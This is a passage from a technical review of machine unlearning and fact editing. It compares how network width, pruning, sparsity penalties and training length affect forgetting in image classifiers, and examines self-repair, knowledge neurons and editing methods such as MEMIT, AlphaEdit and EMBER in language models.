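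Some narrow networks scored well on privacy because they had never memorised the forgotten images. Their loss on those images was already close to their loss on unseen ones before unlearning.

L1-sparsity was the one unlearning method that did not benefit from width. It failed to remove bias in the wide networks, which had memorised the images to be forgotten and received no signal to change their predictions.

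### Changes near the forgotten images

To find out why width helped, Alon and Dar mapped how each network's predictions changed around the forgotten images. They picked one forgotten and two retained images at random and treated each as a point in the space of all possible images. These three points define a plane, and every other point on it is a blend of the three images. They had the network classify 2,500 evenly spaced points on the plane before and after unlearning, and repeated this for 300 planes.

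The change score is the share of points close to a forgotten image (within a distance of 10) whose predicted class changed. The similarity score is the share of all other points whose predicted class stayed the same. Two images are 10 apart if, for example, each of their 3,072 numbers differs by about 0.18.

Both scores should be high for bias removal, but for privacy they should match those of a retrained network, since a private network may still classify the forgotten images correctly. Wide networks usually did better on both counts, again except when L1-sparsity was used for bias removal. Alon and Dar conclude that over-parameterised networks can change their predictions in small regions without changing them elsewhere.

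This supports the claim that redundancy limits side effects, but most points on such a plane are blends of images that no camera would produce. The scores also measure only label changes, so they would not reflect a shrunken margin on a retained image. Alon and Dar did not examine individual units, so the wide networks may or may not have contained clones.

### Removing 95% of the weights first

Jia and colleagues used one-shot magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights in a single step. In their main experiments, they removed 95% of the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, then made it forget one class. They compared the result with a network of the same sparsity retrained without that class, and averaged the results over all ten classes.

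The experiments tested four unlearning methods. Fine-tuning trains the network for ten more epochs on only the retain set, to try to make it forget the rest. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set. Fisher forgetting adds noise to the weights based on their importance to the retain set. Influence unlearning uses the Hessian to estimate how the weights would have differed if the network had been trained without the forget set.

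| Method | Forgotten images misclassified, unpruned | Forgotten images misclassified, 95% pruned | Average gap to retraining, unpruned | Average gap to retraining, 95% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 22.5% | 73.6% | 25.8 | 11.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 93.1% | 98.1% | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Fisher forgetting | 79.9% | 94.8% | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 87.8% | 99.5% | 5.4 | 1.1 |

The average gap is in percentage points and covers errors on the forgotten images, a membership inference attack, and accuracy on retained and test images. A retrained network misclassified all the forgotten images, with or without pruning.

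Pruning narrowed the gap for every method but lowered accuracy. Test accuracy after retraining was 91.8% in the pruned network and 94.8% in the unpruned one, so edits to the pruned network were compared against a lower standard. Gradient ascent removed the class more completely in the pruned network but did more damage to accuracy on retained images, which was 87.7%, compared with 92.6% in the unpruned network.

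The benefit of pruning also varied with the architecture and the forget set. After fine-tuning, a VGG-16 misclassified 28.0% of the forgotten images without pruning and only 34.9% with it. When the forget set was a random 10% of the training images instead of a class, pruning narrowed fine-tuning's average gap in the ResNet-18 from 2.7 to 1.9 points.

The pruning method also mattered. Iterative magnitude pruning, which alternates between training and removing weights, gave the most accurate sparse networks but did not make unlearning more effective. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the method's heavy reliance on the training data, including the images to be forgotten. If they are right, the choice of which weights to keep can itself preserve information about those images, so sparsity alone is not enough to improve unlearning.

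### The error bound and its assumptions

Jia and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why pruning should help. Training adds up many small steps, and gradient ascent tries to undo the steps that came from a forgotten example. But those steps also changed the weights at which the network computed all its later gradients, and gradient ascent does not undo this knock-on effect. For a single forgotten example, the remaining distance from a retrained network's weights is at most about

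½ η² (t − 1) × |m ⊙ (θ_t − θ_0)| × σ(m)

where η is the size of each step, t the number of steps, and θ_t − θ_0 the change in the weights during training. The mask m has a 1 for every weight that remains and a 0 for every pruned weight, so multiplying by it leaves only the movement of the remaining weights. The last factor, σ(m), is the largest curvature of the loss among those weights.

Pruning reduces the number of weights that contribute to the distance. If every weight had moved equally far, removing 95% of them would shrink the distance to √0.05, or 22%, of its former value. The real reduction is probably smaller, because magnitude pruning keeps the largest weights, which may have moved furthest.

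The derivation assumes the mask is fixed before training, and it drops every term above second order in the learning rate η. Those terms are negligible only if the learning rates, summed over all training steps and multiplied by the curvature, come to much less than 1. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the learning rate started at 0.1 and fell twice during roughly 36,000 steps, so the sum is about 1,900. Even with a curvature of 1, the dropped terms would dominate. The formula therefore suggests why pruning might help but cannot predict by how much.

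The bound also measures distance between weights rather than differences in behaviour. A wide network has more flat directions, so its bound may be larger even when its predictions are no further from a retrained network's. The bound is therefore compatible with Alon and Dar's results.

### Where the 77% gain comes from

Jia and colleagues' most prominent result is a 77% gain in unlearning efficacy for fine-tuning. This is a gain in percentage points, from 22.5% of the forgotten class misclassified to 100%, and it does not come from pruning first, which gave a gain of 51 points. It comes from fine-tuning an unpruned network on the retain set with an added penalty:

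loss on the retain set + γ × (|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …)

This is the L1-sparsity method that Alon and Dar later tested. In tests on scattered images, Jia and colleagues got the best results when γ started high and decreased, so that fine-tuning first removed weights and then restored accuracy. Removing a CIFAR-10 class took 2.5 minutes and left test accuracy at 93.4%, while retraining took 43 minutes and gave 94.8%.

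The penalty mattered even more in a Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer. The model misclassified 8.6% of the forgotten class after fine-tuning alone and 98.8% after fine-tuning with the penalty.

### Choosing among models that fit equally well

Fine-tuning without a penalty does so little because the network already fits the retain set. Block and colleagues therefore aim for the simplest model that fits the retain set. One measure of a model's complexity is the sum of its squared weights.

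A made-up model with two parameters shows how this works. It predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and it has learned θ = (3, 1) from two examples:

| Example | Input | Answer | Original prediction | Prediction after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Forgotten | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The original model fits both examples exactly, so the gradient of the squared error is zero on each. Neither further training on the retained example nor gradient ascent on the forgotten one changes the model.

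Every model with θ₁ + θ₂ = 4 fits the retained example. Of these, (2, 2) has the smallest sum of squares, and it no longer gives the forgotten answer. Training from scratch on the retained example alone would produce the same model, because gradient descent from (0, 0) moves only along the direction (1, 1).

To get from (3, 1) to (2, 2) without retraining, Block and colleagues use the gradient of the model's output instead of the gradient of its loss. For the retained example this gradient is (1, 1), however well the model fits. A change to the parameters leaves the retained prediction alone if it is orthogonal to (1, 1), meaning that whatever one parameter loses the other gains. The candidates are therefore (3 − t, 1 + t), with a sum of squares of

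(3 − t)² + (1 + t)² = 10 − 4t + 2t²

which is smallest at t = 1.

In a deep network, orthogonal changes preserve the retained predictions only if they are small. The practical version of the method, MinNorm-OG, therefore alternates between shrinking the part of the weights that is orthogonal to the output gradients of a sample of retained examples and taking an ordinary training step on the retain set to repair any damage. Each shrinking step removes a fraction 1/(1 + λ) of the orthogonal part, where λ is an adjustable setting. With λ = 1, the example model would first move halfway, to (2.5, 1.5). The shrinking works like weight decay confined to directions that don't affect the sampled predictions.

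Complexity can also mean the number of active neurons. Block and colleagues proved that, in a network with one hidden layer, their method can fit the retain set with no more active neurons than there are independent patterns of activity on the retained examples. A highly redundant layer has far fewer such patterns than neurons, so the edit could switch off most of the layer and adjust the outgoing weights of the remaining neurons without changing any prediction on the retained examples.

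The experiments with MinNorm-OG were small. In one, a shallow network was trained on points from a sine curve and some misleading points that all had the value 1.5. After 100 epochs of unlearning the misleading points, the largest deviation from the sine curve had a median of 1.07 for MinNorm-OG, 1.67 for the best competing method and 27.7 for gradient ascent. Even 1.07 is a large deviation for a curve that ranges from −1 to 1.

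Gradient methods work better in practice than the theory implies. In another experiment, the network had to stop recognising digits by shape and rely on their colour. With access to 1% of the retain set, MinNorm-OG achieved this within five epochs, and NegGrad+, which uses only gradients of the loss, did so within eight.

The usual loss for classifiers never quite reaches zero. If a network assigns a probability of 0.999 to the correct class, the gradient for that class's score still has a size of 0.001. Gradient ascent lowers the network's confidence, which makes the next gradient larger, so the edit accelerates. Fine-tuning on retained images raises confidence and makes the gradients even smaller. This probably helps explain why, in Jia and colleagues' unpruned ResNet-18, gradient ascent removed most of a class while fine-tuning left most of it in place.

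### Why width and sparsity can both help

Jia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was still large enough for its task after they pruned 95% of its weights. When they retrained it without one class, it classified 99.99% of the retained images correctly. Its training error was therefore below Alon and Dar's 0.1% threshold, so it would still count as over-parameterised by their definition. Pruning had mainly removed capacity the network did not need, whereas the networks that did badly in Alon and Dar's tests had lost the ability to fit their data.

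Pruning also differs from narrowing in that it can keep all the channels and remove only selected connections. Narrowing a ResNet-18 to 5% of its usual weights would leave about 22% of the usual channels in every layer, because the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width. Neither study varied width and sparsity together, so it remains unclear whether a wide, sparse network is easier to edit than a narrow, dense one with the same number of weights.

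Surplus capacity seems to slow forgetting when a method never uses the forget set. Jia and colleagues repeated their test on ResNet-20s, a smaller design. Fine-tuning without pruning made it misclassify 83.1% of a forgotten CIFAR-10 class, compared with 22.5% in the ResNet-18. Gradient ascent, which does use the forget set, produced a small difference in the other direction, with 88.5% misclassified in the ResNet-20s and 93.1% in the ResNet-18. The designs differ in more than size, but the pattern fits Block and colleagues' analysis. Extra parameters give an edit more ways to preserve the retained predictions, but the edit also needs something to push it away from the original model, such as the forget set or a penalty on complexity.

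The two studies reached opposite conclusions about L1-sparsity because their data and scoring differed. When Jia and colleagues removed a whole class, the retain set contained no images of it. Fine-tuning therefore did not reinforce the class, and the penalty could shrink the weights used to recognise it. In Alon and Dar's tests, most images of the affected classes stayed in the retain set. Training on them continued to reinforce the network's recognition of those classes, including the images it was meant to forget.

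A network retrained from scratch would fail at bias removal for the same reason. When Jia and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 without a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 images, it misclassified only 5.41% of the removed images. L1-sparsity gave 5.35%, so it imitated retraining almost perfectly but would fail almost completely if the aim were to make the network misclassify those images.

### Longer training at the same size

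Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, kept network size fixed and varied training time. In grokking, a network that has already fit its training data suddenly gets much better on new data after a long plateau. They saved one version of each network at the best early stopping point and another after grokking, typically around step 500,000. They applied the same unlearning methods with the same settings to both.

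The table shows how many points of accuracy a ResNet lost when the forget set was 15% of the images in two CIFAR-10 classes. The ∇τ method combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

| Method | Early network, forgotten images | Early network, retained images | Late network, forgotten images | Late network, retained images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | 0.9 | 0.7 | 20.5 | 10.3 |
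| Gradient ascent | 10.8 | 4.0 | 29.1 | 19.0 |
| ∇τ | 29.0 | 17.4 | 52.9 | 15.7 |
| Fisher forgetting | 2.7 | 2.1 | 19.6 | 0.6 |

The late network forgot more with every method. With ∇τ and Fisher forgetting it also lost less accuracy on retained images, but with SCRUB and gradient ascent it lost more. Liang and Li emphasise that its final accuracy on retained images was higher in every case, but this is partly because it started at 100%.

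The early network classified only 79% of the retained images correctly before unlearning. It would count as under-parameterised by Alon and Dar's thresholds. Its small gains and mostly small losses resemble those of their narrow networks. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of training stage from the effect of how well the network fit its data.

SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers in ten classes, allows a better comparison because both networks fit nearly all the retained images. After gradient ascent on a 15% forget set, the late network still recognised 48.5% of retained images and the early one 29.3%. The late network also recognised fewer of the forgotten images. This suggests that training stage matters even when both networks fit the retained images. But with ∇τ and a 30% forget set, the late network did worse on retained images, with 16.4% accuracy compared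 with 26.3% for the early one.

These edits also lowered accuracy on the forget set far more than retraining would have. A retrained SVHN network correctly classified 84.0% of the images in the 15% forget set, while the two networks edited by gradient ascent correctly classified 6.4% and 11.8%. Liang and Li count the lower figure as better, as Alon and Dar do for bias removal, although both figures are far below the retrained network's.

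They attribute the advantage of late networks to the forget set and the retain set pulling the weights in more different directions. They measured the cosine similarity between the two sets' gradients, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet, it fell from 0.999 in the early network to 0.426 in the late one. Vahedifar and colleagues' method follows the forget set's gradient but removes the part that lies along the retain set's. This would leave a fraction √(1 − c²) of the gradient's length, where c is the cosine similarity, or about 4% in the early network and 90% in the late one.

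The late measurement is less certain than it looks. A network that fits all its training images has tiny loss gradients, and their average direction may depend on the few images it classifies with the least confidence. Liang and Li also report the same two similarities for SVHN, to three decimal places, which would be a surprising coincidence.

A further experiment used Sharpness-Aware Minimization, a training method that seeks flat regions of the loss, to test whether flatness explains the result. With gradient ascent on SVHN, networks trained this way fell between the early and late networks. With ∇τ on the 15% forget set, they were less accurate than the early networks, so flatness alone does not explain the advantage.

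The number of copied features, or clones, may also be a factor. Doimo and colleagues found that clones finished forming only some time after a network had fit its training data, so longer training can change redundancy without changing width. Liang and Li did not test for clones.

Liang and Li also compared training examples within a single language model, so that network size and total training time were the same for all of them. They trained Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters, on questions about fictional authors, then separated the examples it had learned well by epoch 20 from those that still improved a lot afterwards. To test unlearning, they measured how much of the answers could still be extracted. Gradient ascent on 50 examples lowered this measure from 0.597 to 0.344 for the early-learned examples and to 0.518 for the others. The early-learned examples may have been easier.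 Liang and Li argue against this because the answers in those examples were slightly longer, but length is a weak measure of difficulty.

### From 10 classes to 1,000

Alon and Dar found the advantage of over-parameterised networks on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, but they plotted the two datasets separately and did not compare the size of the effect. Such a comparison would provide little evidence about class count, because they removed 10% of the images in each affected Tiny ImageNet class but only 2% or 4% in CIFAR-10. They also never removed a whole class, so they did not test whether a class is easier to remove when there are more classes.

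Jia and colleagues removed whole classes from ResNet-18 networks trained on four datasets. The table shows how well fine-tuning worked and how much of the retain set an unpruned network could fit after retraining.

| Dataset | Classes | Forgotten images misclassified, unpruned | Forgotten images misclassified, pruned | Retained images fit after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 10 | 11.5% | 51.9% | 100% |
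| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 22.5% | 73.6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 15.0% | 46.4% | 99.97% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 63.6% | 74.7% | 71.75% |

The pruned networks had lost 95% of their weights, or 83% for ImageNet, where heavier pruning would have reduced accuracy.

The results for the three datasets that the network could fit show no sign that more classes made forgetting easier. In the unpruned networks, the CIFAR-100 result falls between those for the two ten-class datasets. In the pruned networks, it is the lowest. UnAct, by contrast, had to shrink fewer channels to remove a class from a CIFAR-100 network than from a CIFAR-10 network. Unlike fine-tuning, however, UnAct targets the channels that respond to the class.

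ImageNet is the exception, and the number of classes is probably not the main reason. The network could fit only about 72% of its training images, so it probably misclassified many images of the target class before any unlearning. The loss on the retain set also had substantial gradients, so fine-tuning could keep changing the weights.

Gradient ascent on the unpruned networks also does not support the class-count claim. It made the CIFAR-10 network misclassify 93.1% of the forgotten class and the CIFAR-100 network 81.5%. However, CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class. With batches of 256 images, the five epochs that Jia and colleagues used are about 100 steps for CIFAR-10 and 10 for CIFAR-100, so the CIFAR-100 figure may be lower simply because that network was edited for fewer steps.

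## Removing and rewriting facts in language models

Edits to a language model usually target a fact, such as the sport a player is known for, or a skill, such as writing code. Spare capacity is harder to measure in these models than in image classifiers, because later layers respond to changes in earlier ones and can mask part of an edit's effect.

### How layers add up to the next word

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. The embeddings then pass through a series of transformer layers, each with two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so that at the end of "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" the model can draw on the name. The feed-forward part contains ordinary neurons and processes one position at a time. Both parts add their outputs to a running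 total:

z_l = z_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

Here z_l is the total after layer l, a_l is the attention output, and m_l is the feed-forward output. After the last layer, the model rescales the total to a standard size and multiplies it by a matrix of output weights, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The score for "baseball" is therefore a sum of contributions from all the layers, much as an image classifier's score is a sum over units.

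A part's direct effect is its own contribution to this sum. Its total effect is the change in the score when an experimenter ablates the part and lets the later layers respond.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the two effects in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 prompts, each calling for a fact. For each prompt, they ablated one attention or feed-forward part at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts.

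For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than losing its direct effect alone would, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. When one attention layer was ablated, a later one often contributed more to the right token. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. For the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score, so ablating a layer that contributed 2 points would lower the score by only about 0.6.

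Dropout might have explained this, because it gives a network practice at working with missing units. But this model's training did not include dropout.

Redundant clones all contribute to the score at the same time, whereas in this effect later layers change their contributions only after the ablation. An editor who inspected the intact model might therefore not see which layers would compensate.

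### A partial and noisy repair

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested smaller ablations on ordinary text. They ablated single attention heads (each attention layer has several working in parallel) and measured the effects in Pythia-1B on 1 million tokens from its training data. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the missing 0.3 as self-repair.

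Researchers found self-repair in models of several sizes and families, but it was usually incomplete. The amount of repair after ablating the same attention head varied widely between tokens, and sometimes the correct token scored higher after the ablation than before.

Some of the repair came from the rescaling step. If the model divides the running total by S before the ablation and by S′ afterwards, the change in the score is

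(S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

For example, suppose the old score is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. No other part of the model has changed its output, yet more than half the loss seems to have been repaired. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they caution that this figure is rough.

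A few neurons also did much of the repair. In tests on one head of Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last feed-forward layer offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the most helpful neurons varied from prompt to prompt. For one head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Removing a fixed list of backup neurons would therefore leave much of the repair in place.

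### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu offer a simpler explanation for some of this behaviour. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the difference in score between the right and wrong answers.

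They describe any change to a core neuron as a dose:

dose = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the neuron's new activity, m is the midpoint between its normal activities on the two statements, and Δ is its normal activity on the partner statement minus that on the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activity unchanged, 0 makes it the same for both statements, and −1 gives the neuron the activity it would normally have on the partner statement.

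Setting a neuron to zero can be a much larger dose than it appears. If its activity is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the paired false statement, zeroing it on the true statement is a dose of −2. If the activities are 3 and 2, the dose is −5. Both edits do more than remove the information, because they push the neuron's activity below its level on the false statement.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much later neurons, and some combinations of neurons, contributed to the answer at different doses. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contributions roughly followed straight lines:

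contribution = constant + γ × dose

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 neurons and combinations, of which 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which they call counterweights. A counterweight opposes the core's signal in the unedited model and opposes it less as that signal weakens. A true backup that switched on only after a failure would instead produce a flat line followed by a rise.

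Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two doses in between, with R² values of 0.65 to 0.91, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The dose of a standard ablation varies from prompt to prompt, which could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed. However, the main experiments covered only one task, and the researchers selected neurons with output weights linked to words for truth or falsity. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, although the two studies used different tasks and interventions.

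A counterweight can make a fact seem more redundant than it is. Suppose one neuron adds 4 points to a fact's score and a counterweight responds by subtracting 2. Cutting the neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 2. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that another part of the model makes up the other 2 points.

### Facts in overlapping sets of neurons

Earlier work suggests that some facts have more than one source. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, studied BERT, GPT-2 and multilingual versions of both. They first used gradients to find the neurons that contributed most to a correct answer. They then suppressed each neuron alone and kept the ones that hardly lowered the answer's probability when suppressed. Finally, they suppressed those neurons in pairs and recorded every pair that lowered the probability sharply.

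They found such pairs in all four models and called them degenerate knowledge neurons. Larger sets may exist too, but searching for them quickly becomes impractical. Ten neurons form 45 pairs but 1,023 sets of any size.

Passing the test shows that the model can still recall the fact after losing either neuron, but not that both neurons store the same information. Suppose the right answer's logit is 8 higher than that of its only rival, and two neurons each contribute 4.5 to that difference. The right answer has a probability of 99.97% with both neurons, 97% with one and 27% with neither. The pair would pass the test even if one neuron responded to "Tanzania" and the other to "capital".

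These neurons may also help with other facts, so deleting a pair can have side effects. The language used to locate the neurons also matters. Chen and colleagues scored edits by how much more they changed the target fact than an unrelated one, with 2 meaning no difference. Editing neurons located in one language and testing the fact in the other gave scores of only 2.1 to 2.4. Editing neurons common to English and Chinese gave 2.4 and 2.5 in English, and 7.2 and 8.9 in Chinese.

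### Why a successful edit does not locate a fact

Many methods for rewriting facts treat a feed-forward layer as a lookup table. The layer receives a key, which is a pattern of activity for a subject, and returns an output called a value. The MEMIT method changes the weights of several layers so that the subject's key leads to a new answer. It normally targets early layers because previous experiments suggested that these layers store the facts.

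In *Everything Is Editable*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024) used MEMIT to edit five consecutive layers at a time and varied the starting layer. The success rate was largely the same wherever they started. They concluded that the model's knowledge is distributed across the network.

The result is also compatible with a fact stored in one place. Suppose "Paris" scores 10 and "Rome" scores 4 for a prompt about the capital of France. An edit that adds 8 points to "Rome" makes it win 12 to 10, whether those points come from layer 5 or layer 20. Everything that gave "Paris" its 10 points is still there. A successful edit shows that the edited layer can influence the answer, but the old fact may be stored in that layer, another one or several.

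The choice of token affected success much more than the choice of layer. MEMIT succeeded on 74.8% of questions when it edited the model's response at the last token of the subject's name, but on only 37.6% when it edited at the last token of the question. The success rate of ROME, a related method, fell from 77.9% to 44.1% with the same change.

### Pruning the neurons behind a skill

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, removed whole skills by cutting neurons. They scored each neuron by

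importance to the forget set / (importance to the retain set + ε)

where importance is usually the neuron's average absolute activity, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The ratio resembles the one in Selective Synaptic Dampening, but it needs no gradients. The researchers removed 2% of the feed-forward neurons at a time and recalculated the scores after each cut, partly because the Hydra effect could make other neurons more important.

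In the largest OPT model tested, with 6.7 billion parameters, an edit that reduced accuracy on computer code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20%. A smaller edit reduced accuracy by about 35% on code and 5% on general text. Removing only Python while keeping other programming languages was harder, presumably because Python shares more neurons with those languages than code shares with general text.

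Smaller cuts were enough to reduce toxicity, a narrower target. The researchers removed 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons from Llama-2-7B. The share of toxic outputs fell from 1.5% to zero, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 33.6% to 33.0%. The model was rarely toxic to begin with, so this was an easier test than removing code.

Skills were easier to separate in OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa, which were trained with dropout, than in Pythia, which was trained without it. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected the opposite, because dropout should encourage redundancy. In the scene classifier described earlier, dropout did make single units less important to individual classes. But the language models also differed in other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of dropout.

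All the experiments ran on one consumer graphics card. The researchers did not test how quickly further training would restore the skills, because of the cost.

### Suppressing neurons that hide a fact

A later study, *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), suggests that this test is essential. It examined unlearning in the 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5. The study estimated a neuron's influence on an answer as its activity multiplied by the slope of the answer's probability with respect to that activity. A neuron with positive influence makes the answer more likely, and one with negative influence makes it less likely.

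Erasing a fact should reduce the influence of the neurons that support it. Most methods instead left those neurons largely intact and mainly increased the influence of neurons that suppress the fact, especially in the parts of attention that decide which tokens to draw on. This is like leaving 10 points in favour of "Paris" and adding 7 points against it. Further training can then restore the answer just by weakening the suppression.

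To test this, Yang and colleagues retrained the edited models on 10% of the forgotten questions about celebrities and measured accuracy on the rest. Retraining raised Llama's accuracy from 0% to 68.4% when the model had been edited by gradient ascent, and to 48.1% when it had been edited by a method that also trained on the retain set. They then added to the second method a penalty on changes in negative influence, so that training has to reduce the positive influence instead. With this penalty, which they call SSIUU, retraining raised accuracy to only 14.8%. Retraining on 1,000 unrelated examples raised accuracy to 33.3% without the penalty and 13.3% with it.

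These percentages come from three-option questions, and the test included only those the edited model had answered wrongly. A model that guessed again at random would score about 33%, so the result of 68.4% shows that knowledge survived. But a score of 14.8% may partly mean that retraining changed few answers.

Another test gives clearer evidence of erasure. Yang and colleagues used the activity in middle layers to choose between the right answer and one wrong answer, so chance accuracy was 50%. Without the penalty, accuracy in some layers fell to about 20%. Accuracy that far below chance means the model must still hold information about the right answer. With the penalty, accuracy was close to 50%.

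The penalty worked less consistently on a second dataset, about fictional authors. It limited recovery after training on some of the forgotten facts but made almost no difference after training on unrelated examples. It also makes unlearning require more computation, because Yang and colleagues have to estimate influences at every training step.

### Editing embeddings as well as neurons

Most methods for removing facts leave the embeddings alone, although these also carry information. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, introduced EMBER in June 2026 to remove a concept from the embeddings of related tokens. The method approximates each embedding as a sum of directions shared with other tokens. "Harry" might have one direction in common with "Hogwarts" and others in common with ordinary names. EMBER finds the directions that belong to the concept and subtracts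 them:

new embedding = old embedding − δ × (sum of the concept's contributions)

where δ sets the strength of the edit. After one such edit for Harry Potter, combined with feed-forward edits, a Gemma model could still describe Prince Harry but no longer answered a question about the main character in Harry Potter.

Suslik and colleagues tested the method on 18 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. It changed at most 174 token embeddings per concept, or 0.136% of Llama's vocabulary. On multiple-choice questions with four options, editing the embeddings alone lowered Llama's accuracy on the concept from 84.4% to 45.8%. Adding random noise to the same embeddings lowered it only to 76.9%.

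In the full version, the researchers also edited the feed-forward layers, where each feature they looked for involved 1% of a layer's neurons. They found about 100 relevant features per concept across Llama's 32 layers, or about three per layer, so these features involved at most roughly 3% of the feed-forward neurons on average. The edit affects more of the layer than this, because it removes each feature's direction from the whole layer's weights.

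The combined edit lowered accuracy on the concept to 29.1%, close to the 25% expected by chance. Further training on paragraphs about the concept raised accuracy to only 35%. RMU, an older method that pushes the model's internal activity on the target text towards random values, lowered accuracy to 22.8%, but the same training raised it to 70%. Adding EMBER to RMU reduced accuracy after this training to 47%.

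The table compares the three approaches. Their targets differ, so the figures do not rank them.

| Method | Cost | Example of side effects | Accuracy on the target after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective pruning | Neuron activity on two sets of text, one consumer graphics card | OPT lost about 20% of its accuracy on general text while losing 80% on code | Not tested |
| SSIUU | Further training with an added penalty | Llama's accuracy on other facts fell from 89.2% to 84.7% | 14.8%, three options |
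| EMBER with feed-forward edits | A search for features in 600 sentences per concept, with no further training of the model | Llama's accuracy on similar topics fell from 92.4% to 76.4% | 35%, four options |

EMBER edits few tokens, but this does not guarantee small side effects. Performance fell most on topics similar to the removed concept, much as removing a class of images tends to harm performance on similar classes. Suslik and colleagues edited only English tokens, so a model might still recall the concept in another language.

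### Writing in unused directions

Rewriting a fact should not change what the layer returns for other keys. AlphaEdit (Fang et al., 2025) is designed to prevent such changes by restricting each update to directions that the preserved keys do not use.

Suppose the columns of K are the preserved keys and W is the layer's weight matrix. If the keys are linearly independent, the projection onto the unused directions is

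P = I − K(KᵀK)⁻¹Kᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying any preserved key by P gives zero. If Δ is the proposed update, the edited layer therefore returns the same values for these keys as before:

(W + ΔP)K = WK + ΔPK = WK

In a made-up example, W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), the preserved key is (1, 0), and P keeps only a key's second number. The goal is to change the output for a new key, (1, 1), from (3, 3) to (3, 5). The smallest ordinary update adds 1 to both entries in the second row of W. The projected update adds 2 to only the last entry in that row.

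| Weights | Output for the preserved key | Output for the new key |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 0) | (3, 3) |
| After the ordinary update | (2, 1) | (3, 5) |
| After the projected update | (2, 0) | (3, 5) |

The orthogonal updates for unlearning described earlier protect a deep network's predictions only when the steps are small. Here the protection is exact for updates of any size because the layer's output is a linear function of the key.

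The method depends on directions that the preserved keys leave unused. If the new key were (1, 0.1), only 0.1 of it would lie in the unused direction, and the projected update would have to add 20 instead of 2. If the preserved keys covered every direction, P would be zero and no edit would be possible. Each new fact that later edits must preserve can use up another direction.

Real keys probably use almost every direction at least slightly, so an editor has to treat the least-used directions as free. The preserved keys are also only a sample of what the model has learned, so other keys, including those for related facts, may overlap with the edited directions.

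### More edits and larger models

*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested AlphaEdit on 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters. The edits covered knowledge in biology, economics, history and physics, and used between 1 and 10,000 training samples. Accuracy on the edited material improved, reaching 50% to 60% in economics, but accuracy on unrelated subjects fell, especially in mid-sized models.

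This trade-off was milder in larger models. They needed more samples to change than small models, which changed after only a few, but they kept more of their other knowledge. This is consistent with larger models having more unused directions, but the 13 models came from six families and also differed in design and training.

The researchers also measured how much editing changed a model's outputs from their original state. They used a logarithmic scale, adjusted to run from 0 to 1 for each model. The change was 0.14 after 1 sample, 0.52 after 10, 0.61 after 100 and 0.65 after both 1,000 and 10,000. Most of the change on this scale had happened by the tenth sample.

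The levelling off does not mean further edits are harmless, because many of the 10,000 samples were different questions about connected facts rather than independent edits. Their keys may overlap, in which case they would use up fewer directions than the same number of unrelated facts.

Contradictions were a common side effect of editing. As the number of samples grew, accuracy on the edited facts levelled off or fell, and the models often kept the old fact when asked about it in reverse. In open-ended answers, Luo and colleagues found a contradiction rate of 30% after editing and 12% after an unlearning method. The rate of unwanted changes to related facts was 35% after editing and 15% after unlearning. Editing 1,000 samples took about 6 hours on a high-end graphics card, compared with about 12 minutes for unlearning.

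### What counts as a class

If each token counts as a class, Llama-3.1 has about 128,000 classes and Gemma-2 has 256,000. But removing a fact is different from removing a class, because a model that forgets that Paris is the capital of France must still be able to write "Paris" in other sentences. Facts also do not form a fixed list, since the same knowledge can be divided into facts in many ways.

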